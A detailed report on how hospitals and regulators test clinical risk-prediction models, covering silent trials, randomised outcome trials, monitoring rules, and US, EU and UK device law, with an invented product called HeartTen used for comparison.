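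A high risk of bias means that readers can't rely on the reported performance. Some of the 250 models may predict better than their studies can show, but a doctor can't tell which ones, so the reviewers reasonably conclude that none is fit for use. Transformers can avoid some of these faults, since a model given the whole record doesn't need a statistician to select predictors, but other faults can remain. For example, Comet sorts each blood test result into one of ten bands, which an assessor could question under PROBAST+AI's item on continuous predictors.

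### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the model scores real patients as they receive care, but the staff treating them don't see the scores. Researchers can therefore compare the predictions with outcomes that the model did not influence. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) describe a major gap in local evidence on performance, equity and safety, and silent trials are one way to fill it.

Live data often differ from the research copy. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* (2025) reports that the distributions of a model's inputs changed when the model moved to the live record, even though the team had carefully matched each input to its source.

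*The silent trial* (2022) describes a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in infants. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, no better than chance, when the team ran it silently on new patients. The infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed. After the team corrected for these changes, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two silent datasets. This model used images, but a change in units or diagnosis codes could similarly degrade a model that uses health records.

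A model may also have to run with fewer inputs once it is live. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality* (2026) describes a model that predicts death in hospital after surgery. The full version used 58 inputs and had an AUROC of 0.925, while the live version used 32 and had an AUROC of 0.874. The live version's AUROC was still higher than the 0.814 of the simple grade that anaesthetists give each patient, but its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.111, barely above the grade's 0.103. The model may therefore add little for the patients ranked at highest risk, who are the ones a hospital would act on.

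#### How long to run one

A silent trial has to last longer than the prediction window. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* (2026) is the protocol for a trial of a model that predicts opioid overdose within three months. The model calculates scores weekly and first ran silently for four months. By the end of that period, only patients scored in the first month had been followed for a full three months, so researchers need to keep counting overdoses after the silent phase ends to check calibration properly.

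Longer prediction windows make silent trials harder. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* (2026) describes a model at Amsterdam UMC that runs silently every morning on the day's cardiology outpatients. It predicts unplanned admission or death within two years, so the first complete outcomes arrive two years after launch. The paper's results come from past records, and the team plans prospective and randomised tests. For a ten-year score, a silent trial can check little more than the inputs, the number of people flagged and the first year or two of events.

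#### What silent trials usually measure

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical measures such as AUROC and predictive value. Far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians found in the same patients, and some did so more thoroughly than others. There were no formal guidelines for silent trials, which Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes as concerning.

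Without such a check, a silent trial can have the same errors as the research database. If a hospital fails to record half its cases of kidney disease, those cases will be missing from the live record too.

### Transformers on live data

Examples of transformer risk models running on live data are hard to find. The published tests of Delphi-2M, Comet, TRisk, SurvivEHR and the blood clot model all use past records. The nearest examples from 2025 and 2026 are AI systems that interpret clinical notes, often using large language models, which are also transformers.

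*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025) describes COMPOSER-LLM, which adds a language model to an existing sepsis predictor, COMPOSER, to reduce false alarms without missing more cases. The team ran it silently in the two emergency departments of UC San Diego Health, where it took in laboratory results, vital signs, drugs and clinical notes every hour.

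The researchers also had two doctors check whether there was reason to suspect a bacterial infection when the false alarms occurred. This is useful because an alarm for a patient with pneumonia but no sepsis wastes less time than an alarm for a healthy one. But both doctors co-wrote the study, and independent reviewers would have been more convincing.

*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (2026) reports a three-month silent test of a system that looks for side effects of cancer immunotherapy in clinical notes. The system processed 884 notes and performed worse than it had on past records. Its severity grades matched human review in 62% of notes, and its judgements of whether the treatment caused the event matched in 87%. The system detects events that doctors have already written about, so the test provides little evidence about predicting future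 ones.

Neither system resembles a model that estimates ten-year risk from a patient's lifetime of medical codes. Models of that kind are still largely untested on live data.

### Early supervised use

After a silent trial, a small group of staff can start using the scores under close observation. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* says researchers should measure at this stage whether staff understand the score, how often they override it, whether they trust it too readily and how it changes their work. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* (2026) also advises documenting how clinicians review, override or act on a model's recommendations, starting before its accuracy is established.

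The record of overrides needs to include patients' outcomes, because the override rate alone doesn't show whether doctors were right to dismiss the alarms. Suppose they dismiss 150 of 200 alarms, a rate of 75%. If two of those 150 patients become seriously ill, the doctors are filtering out false alarms well, but if 30 do, they are ignoring a useful warning.

Early studies are too small to establish safety. If researchers observe 300 patients and none suffers a serious harm from the score, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1%. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of patients, so ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 patients.

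### Trials of patient outcomes

*AI as an intervention* (2025) argues that researchers should judge a medical AI system by whether it improves patients' outcomes, as they would a treatment. Few studies do this. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reviewed 11 studies of sepsis alerts, only three of which looked at what happened to care or to patients.

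#### TREWS and the problem of who responds

Among 6,877 patients with sepsis in five hospitals, confirming a TREWS sepsis alert within three hours was linked to mortality 3.3 percentage points lower. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 5.1 points after adjustment for differences between the patients, and a relative reduction of 18.7%.

Nobody randomised how quickly clinicians responded, so other differences could explain some or all of the gap. Suppose half the patients are on well-staffed wards, where 12% die and staff confirm 75% of alerts in time. The other half are on busy wards, where 18% die and staff confirm 25% in time. Even if the alerts have no effect, 13.5% of patients with a prompt response die, compared with 16.5% of the others. Adjusting for how ill each patient is would not remove a difference caused by staffing.

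The study also compared fast and slow responses to the same alert. Even if faster responses caused the entire 3.3-point difference, that would not be the effect of installing TREWS, because some of the patients who got a fast response would have received prompt treatment without it.

*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) has a more serious form of this problem. Among 2,906 patients with an alert, the researchers compared those whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours against the rest. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the first group (about 15 people) and 2.07% of the second (about 31). A patient whose heart stopped two hours after the alert, before anyone had responded, would apparently count in the second group. This could make a prompt response look protective even if it had no effect.

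#### Randomised trials

The best outcome evidence for a record-based model comes from CONCERN, an early warning system for hospital patients. NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial in which researchers randomised 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use the system or not. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% with the system and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 admissions. The American Medical Informatics Association reports a 35.6% reduction in the risk of death. The raw percentages imply 42%, so the lower figure presumably comes from an adjusted analysis. Patients also left hospital more than half a day sooner on average.

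CONCERN uses what nurses enter in the record, and a worried nurse is likely to check a patient more often and write more. The model therefore relies on a clinician's suspicion. This was a weakness in the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, but it seems to be useful in CONCERN because the score passes one nurse's concern on to the rest of the team. Researchers looking only at past records could have dismissed the model for telling staff what one of them already knew. Only a trial could show that sharing this information was associated with fewer deaths.

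In a randomised trial in a Thai hospital's emergency department, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under usual care. Faster treatment should help, but this result does not show that fewer patients died. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes another randomised trial, with 15,965 patients, in which an AI system used electrocardiograms to predict the risk of death and warned doctors about high-risk patients. Mortality at 90 days was 3.6% with the warnings and 4.3% without them. The benefit was mainly among the high-risk patients, as one would expect if the warnings caused it.

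Further trials are under way or have yet to report outcomes. The overdose trial randomises primary care practices to three groups in a health system with 181 practices. *Development to implementation to evaluation* (Morrison, Overley and colleagues, 2026) describes PRECISE, a trial of an algorithm that sorts sepsis patients into subtypes and can suggest an alternative treatment. The researchers built the eligibility check, randomisation and alert into the record software of six Emory hospitals, which removes much of the work that makes trials expensive.

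In *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Han, Acosta and colleagues counted 86 randomised trials of medical AI by 2024, most of them in imaging. The main result was positive in 81% of the trials. Such a high rate suggests that some disappointing trials were never published, or that many trials measured outcomes that are easy to improve.

#### Size and design

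Trials of mortality need to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in risk from p₁ to p₂ at the usual significance level:

patients per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall from 0.95% to 0.55%, as in CONCERN, requires about 7,300 patients per group. Researchers need more if they randomise whole units, because patients in the same unit tend to have similar outcomes. The number is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of patients per unit and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 810 patients per unit and a correlation of only 0.001, the factor is 1.8, so each group needs about 13,200 patients. Detecting a relative reduction of 10% instead of 42% would require about 156,000 patients per group before this adjustment.

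Hospitals that want every ward to have the score eventually can use a stepped design, in which all wards start without it and switch to it in random order. Most of the data with the score then come from later in the study, so other changes over time can distort the results. Suppose mortality falls steadily from 4% to 3% over a year for unrelated reasons, while wards switch at an even pace. Average mortality will be about 3.67% without the score and 3.33% with it, even if the score has no effect. Researchers therefore have to compare, at each date, the wards that have switched with those that have not.

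A trial tests the model, threshold, staff and available treatment together. If a hospital lowers the alarm threshold or has no spare nurses to respond, it can't assume it will get the same benefit.

### Monitoring and rules for withdrawal

A model that passed a trial can still fail later, so a hospital needs to decide in advance what would make it stop using the model. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review of oversight after launch, found that studies repeatedly call for a named owner, ways to report problems and a plan for retiring models. The review found little direct evidence of how organisations do these things in practice.

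Rules based on outcomes have to allow for chance. Suppose a hospital expects 40 events every three months. By chance alone, the ratio of observed to expected events will usually fall between 0.69 and 1.31. If the hospital reviews the model whenever the ratio leaves that range, it will have a false alarm about once every five years. It will quickly notice if events double, but will probably miss a rise of 20%. With a full year of data and 160 expected events, the range narrows to between 0.85 and 1.15, and the hospital has about a 70% chance of noticing the same rise.

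Faults in the data can be found much sooner than faults in the predictions. If a laboratory changes its software and blood results stop reaching the model, the share of patients with missing results will jump the same day, and the number of people flagged each week may change soon afterwards.

An invented hospital might adopt these rules for a score that predicts admission within three months:

- The software hides all scores if more than 5% of patients are missing a type of data that usually arrives.
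- A named doctor reviews the model if the ratio over 12 months leaves the range from 0.85 to 1.15, or if the ratio for any large ethnic or age group leaves a wider range set in advance.
- Staff return to the previous method if the review finds no explanation within a month.
- A new version runs silently beside the old one before it replaces it.

The second rule leads to a review rather than immediate withdrawal because a low ratio can mean that staff have used the scores to prevent admissions. The hospital can distinguish this from model error by withholding the scores from a small, randomly chosen set of practices. If the ratio stays near 1 in those practices but falls in the others, the scores are probably helping. Patients in the practices without scores miss any benefit, so the hospital should stop the comparison once the answer is clear.

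### Lighter evidence for service planning

The full sequence of studies can take years, and some uses may not need it. A hospital estimating next week's bed needs uses only the sum of the patients' predicted probabilities. If each of 200 patients has a 30% chance of still being in the hospital, it should expect them to need 60 beds, give or take about 13. A model that gave every patient 30% would have an AUROC of 0.5 but would be just as good for this purpose.

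A silent trial may be enough for a model that helps a hospital plan its beds. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026) describes one at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. A model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months, and staff could not see the predictions. Most lengths of stay are known within days or weeks, so a hospital can correct the model quickly. The hospital has to plan with some estimate anyway, so the fair comparison is with the method it already uses. If a mistake means a few empty beds, a randomised trial could cost far more than the errors it prevents.

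The argument against this is that planning decisions also affect patients. Suppose two districts each have 100 people who will need a heart clinic next year, but doctors in the second district record only half of their cases. A model trained on those records predicts 100 patients in the first district and 50 in the second, and the health service divides appointments accordingly. This harms people in the second district, who wait longer and are less likely to be diagnosed, even though no doctor used a score to treat anyone. Because fewer people are diagnosed there, the next year's records seem to confirm the prediction.

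The way a hospital uses a model can also change. Staff may first use a predicted stay of four days to plan beds, then start treating it as a discharge target once it appears on a ward screen. The hospital would then be using the model to guide care, with evidence only for its use in planning bed numbers.

Less evidence is therefore reasonable when staff use only totals, can check them within weeks and cannot see individual scores. Planners should also compare predicted with actual need in each district and patient group, measuring actual need from a source other than the model's training records, such as a survey or a screening programme. Item 8a of TRIPOD+AI covers part of this by requiring researchers to report whether they assessed the outcome in the same way across social groups.

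## What regulators require

Medical device law determines whether a developer must show a regulator any evidence before selling a risk score. Whether software counts as a medical device depends on what its developer intends it to do, so the same transformer can be a research tool in a university and a medical device in a clinic.

This section uses an invented product, HeartTen, to compare the rules. A small company trains a transformer on general-practice records and licenses it to the maker of a record system. When a doctor opens the record of a patient aged 40 to 79, the screen shows the patient's probability of a first heart attack or stroke within ten years. The model uses every diagnosis, prescription and test result on file. If the probability is 10% or more, the screen also shows a suggestion to discuss a statin.

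### The American test for exempt software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern of repeated measurements from a monitor.
2. It works from medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
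3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated 29 January, gives the agency's current interpretation. The guidance is not legally binding, but it indicates when the agency intends to act.

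HeartTen probably meets the first criterion, because blood pressure readings from separate appointments generally do not count as a pattern. Hourly pulse and oxygen readings do, so a transformer that uses hourly readings from intensive care would not meet the criterion.

The second criterion is harder to meet because FDA expects "well-understood and accepted sources" to support the relevance of the information to patient care. In one of its examples, a cardiovascular score no longer gets lenient treatment when the developer adds genetic variants with no established relevance. HeartTen uses thousands of codes, many of which have no established link to heart attacks. The guidance has no example of a model that uses a patient's whole record, so the company can't be sure how the agency would treat HeartTen.

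### Single risk scores and time-critical alarms

The 2022 version of the guidance stated that a risk score for a specific disease failed the third criterion. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that FDA has deleted that statement. Software that gives one specific output still fails the criterion, but FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria. An official confirmed at a public briefing that this policy covers single risk scores (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, transcript, 2026).

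Such a score is still legally a device, and the agency could change its policy without a new law. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) notes that the agency has not explained how it will judge whether only one output is appropriate.

The prediction window can decide how the agency treats a score, as these examples from the guidance show:

| Software | FDA's intention |
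|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Not to enforce device rules |
| Does the same for the next 24 hours | To regulate |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Not to enforce device rules |
| Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care | To regulate |
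| Raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke | To regulate |

The 24-hour score fails the fourth criterion because a doctor would not have time to consider its basis. The FDA also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which is stronger when people have to act quickly. A sepsis alarm like Epic's is therefore a device under this guidance, even though doctors could look up the blood results behind it.

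There is no fixed cut-off between 24 hours and 90 days. FDA staff said at the briefing that neither predicting harm within 24 hours nor being used in acute care by itself makes software a device. A score that predicts kidney injury 48 hours ahead could be a device or not, depending on how quickly staff have to respond.

### Whether a doctor can review a transformer's reasoning

HeartTen's ten-year window gives a doctor plenty of time to review the score, so whether it meets the fourth criterion depends on what the doctor can learn about the score. FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe the intended users and patients, the required inputs, the general method, the data behind that method and the results of validation studies. The output should also identify missing or unexpected data for the individual patient.

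The closest example to HeartTen is software that uses a patient's record to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and doctors have time to consider its suggestions. It still fails because doctors can't tell which information it uses from the record, don't get enough detail about the development and validation data, and don't learn which variables most influenced the recommendation.

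Software that uses a transformer can in principle meet the criterion for independent review. FDA staff, when asked about large language models, said that software using one may meet the criterion if the software sufficiently enables such review. The developer does not have to explain every number in the network.

An attention weight in one layer does not measure how much an event contributes to the final risk, so showing a doctor the weights would not be enough, either in my example or in a real system with many layers.

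Recalculating the score without one entry is more informative. If Ruth's score falls from 14% to 9% when the software removes her diabetes diagnosis, her doctor knows that the model relies on it, but not whether it should. Delphi-2M, for example, predicts much higher rates of septicaemia for people with other hospital entries, partly because hospital data were missing for some participants.

HeartTen would have a stronger case if it used 20 well-known risk factors instead of the whole record. But the whole record may be the reason to use a transformer, since TRisk's advantage over QRISK3 came from the record, the network or both. The company can ask the agency for a decision before launch.

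### Evidence and change plans for regulated devices

If the agency regulates HeartTen, the company will probably need 510(k) clearance, which means showing that the product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. If no similar product exists, the company can use the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device. Either way, it would have to submit test results for the intended patients, but not necessarily a randomised trial.

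The FDA has not finalised its guidance on AI-enabled devices but hopes to do so over the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). In August 2026, the agency also asked for comments on how to assess and monitor devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Models that simulate a patient's future might count as generative AI, depending on how the agency defines the term.

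Retraining a regulated model can require a new submission. To avoid this, a developer can ask the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan has three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for making and testing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

HeartTen's plan might allow yearly retraining if the C-index falls by no more than 0.01 and the ratio of observed to expected events stays between 0.9 and 1.1 in every age group. It could also allow recalibration for each health system. Switching to a one-year window or adding 30-year-olds would probably change the intended use and need a new submission.

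A worse model can also pass if the plan's tests are poor. As in the earlier retraining example, a model retrained after doctors have acted on its scores can pass the calibration test and still lead them to stop a treatment that works, so the protocol needs to account for treatment.

### The end of federal "model cards"

A separate American rule covers record systems. Hospitals need federally certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programmes, and the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the certification criteria.

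From January 2025, certified software that included a predictive tool had to give users 31 facts about the tool, known as source attributes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that these covered who built and funded the tool, its intended use and population, its known risks, its training data, and how developers validated and maintained it. According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), the duty applied to tools supplied as part of certified software. A tool that a hospital bought separately could fall outside it.

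On 26 October 2026, ONC finalised HTI-5, a rule that eliminates these "AI model cards", according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) sets the effective date at 60 days after publication, which is 27 December 2026, though a few amendments take effect on 1 January 2027. The rule is otherwise narrower than the original proposal, removing 14 of the 60 certification criteria instead of 34, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026).

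ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI as reasons for the proposed change, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. Perhaps few doctors opened the model cards, but a hospital's analysts could have used them to compare products or plan a local test.

The labelling FDA recommends under its fourth criterion covers much of the same information. HeartTen's developer would still need to provide this labelling to qualify for lenient treatment, but FDA would not normally check it before sale.

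### Device classes in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation explicitly includes prediction and prognosis among the medical purposes that make software a device. Its Rule 11 sorts software used for diagnostic or treatment decisions by the harm those decisions could cause:

| Possible harm | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible deterioration in health | III |
| Serious deterioration in health, or surgery | IIb |
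| Other harm | IIa |

HeartTen would be at least class IIa. A missed heart attack can kill, so a literal reading of the regulation might put the score in a higher class. But under EU guidance, the class also depends on how directly the software determines treatment, and HeartTen only prompts a discussion about prevention, so class IIa seems most likely. The European Commission proposed revising the regulation, including its software rules, in December 2025, so the class could change.

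From class IIa upwards, a notified body (an independent organisation approved by national authorities) must assess the product before sale. The company would have to show that the score is scientifically linked to cardiovascular disease, that the software calculates it correctly, and that it performs well in the intended patients. It would also need a plan for collecting evidence after launch. A randomised trial is not automatically required.

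### The AI Act and its two dates

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. An AI medical device is high-risk if a notified body has to assess it, which would include HeartTen. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* concludes that the political agreement of May 2026 kept these devices in the high-risk category, although some in the industry had hoped for an exemption. Machinery did get relief, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that most AI requirements for machines will now come through machinery law.

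The July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to two dates:

- **2 December 2027** applies to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients.
- **2 August 2028** applies to AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, including medical devices.

The later date therefore applies to HeartTen. IntuitionLabs' *EU Digital Omnibus Pharma AI Medical Device Compliance* gives the same date for qualifying medical-device AI. The original date for such products was 2 August 2027, according to Baker McKenzie's *Medical Device AI in Limbo* (2026). A model that ranks patients in an emergency department might have to meet the earlier deadline, because emergency triage is an Annex III use even when the software is also a medical device.

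The developer must manage risks throughout the product's life, use relevant and sufficiently representative data, keep technical documentation, record the system's operation automatically and allow for human oversight. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The notified body can check these duties and those under device law in a single assessment.

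The Act has its own version of a change plan. If the developer specifies changes in advance and the first assessment covers them, they do not count as a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment.

### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which apply in Great Britain, follow an older EU directive and place much decision-support software in class I, the lowest risk class. HeartTen would probably be in this class. The company would assess its own product, declare that it complied and register it with the MHRA. No outside body would review the evidence.

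For several years, the MHRA has planned to move more software into higher classes, which would require outside assessment. In September 2025 it announced a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. A company planning a 2027 launch therefore needs to check which classification rules will apply then.

Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter, more detailed duties to monitor devices in use and report serious incidents. The MHRA and the American and Canadian regulators have jointly published principles for change plans, but these are not a binding approval scheme.

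Great Britain also accepts many devices with EU approval, so HeartTen could enter the market after assessment by an EU notified body. Northern Ireland follows EU device law.

### HeartTen in three markets

| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Device, possibly without enforcement | Device, probably class IIa | Device, probably class I under the 2002 regulations |
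| Review before sale | None if FDA does not enforce; otherwise FDA | Notified body | None outside the company |
| Main evidence | Validation described in the labelling, or a submission to FDA | Clinical evaluation, plus AI Act documentation from August 2028 | Clinical evaluation that the company keeps on file |
| Retraining | An approved change plan can cover it if FDA regulates the product | Notified body reviews significant changes | Company assesses the change |

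Of the three, the EU would demand the most for this product, but none would normally require a trial showing that patients have fewer heart attacks when doctors use the score. Passing a device assessment is therefore weaker evidence that a product helps patients than the randomised trial of CONCERN, the early warning system linked to fewer hospital deaths.

### Prediction windows, ages and censoring

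None of these rules has a specific requirement to explain how the developer handled censoring. The other two facts come under broader headings:

| Rule | Prediction window | Ages covered | Censoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA decision-support guidance | Part of the purpose, but not named | Part of the intended patient population | Not named |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Part of the intended purpose, but not named | Part of the patient target group | Not named |
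| EU AI Act | Part of the intended purpose, but not named | Part of the description of intended users and groups | Not named, but developers must examine data gaps and assumptions |
| UK 2002 regulations | Part of the intended purpose, but not named | Part of the information needed for safe use | Not named |

A developer describing HeartTen's purpose would almost have to mention the ten-year period, but could more easily leave out the gap or the number of people observed at age 79. The American model cards also had no separate heading for censoring, so removing them did not end any requirement to disclose it.

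The omission could hide a large error in predicted risk. Suppose HeartTen's developer counted everyone who left a practice early as healthy. In the earlier example, this lowered the estimated ten-year risk to 13.8%, when the true risk was 18.1%. The label could accurately describe the patients, the network and the AUROC without revealing the error. A notified body or the FDA could ask about it during a review, but a doctor reading the label would not know to ask. Reporting guidelines partly fill this gap, but they apply to published studies rather than products.

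### Who is responsible for local testing

Device law places most duties on the manufacturer, the company that sells the product under its own name. For HeartTen, that could be the small company or the record-system vendor, depending on whose name it is sold under. The manufacturer has to show that the score works for its intended patients, but usually doesn't have to show that it works at every site that installs it.

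The vendor can introduce errors even if the model is sound. In 2016 the MHRA investigated a fault in the QRISK2 calculator (the predecessor of QRISK3) built into SystmOne, a record system used by general practices in England. The fault was in the software's implementation rather than the published equations. HeartTen could also give wrong risk scores if the vendor mapped a diagnosis code wrongly or left out recent blood tests.

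Hospitals and practices that use a high-risk system also have duties under the AI Act. They must follow the system's instructions, assign trained people to oversee it, monitor its operation and keep its logs. If they control the input data, they must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. In England, NHS safety standards require both the manufacturer and the organisation that installs the software to assess clinical hazards. None of these duties clearly requires a local calibration study before use.

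Under the AI Act, a hospital takes on the manufacturer's responsibilities if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or gives another system a new, high-risk purpose. The hospital should have the manufacturer's agreement before it recalibrates the score, even if it only adds a constant to every patient's log-odds.

Models that hospitals build themselves are harder to regulate. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, argues that Congress should create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that he opposes both regulating these models as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated. Such a framework could require local tests, which these centres are well placed to run because they have the model, the records and the outcomes.

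A small practice has too few heart attacks and strokes to check the model's predictions precisely on its own. If it scores 2,000 people with an average risk of 0.9% a year, it should expect 18 events in the first year, which gives the observed-to-expected ratio a margin of error of about ±46%. The vendor could pool 100 such practices to reduce the margin to about ±5%, then check whether any region or age group differed from the rest.

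The purchase contract can assign these tasks. The developer would supply the prediction window, ages, censoring method and expected calibration. The vendor would check the code mapping, store every score and pool the outcomes. The practice would record diagnoses and treatments and decide whether to keep using the score. The contract also needs to name who pays for the tests and who can switch the score off.
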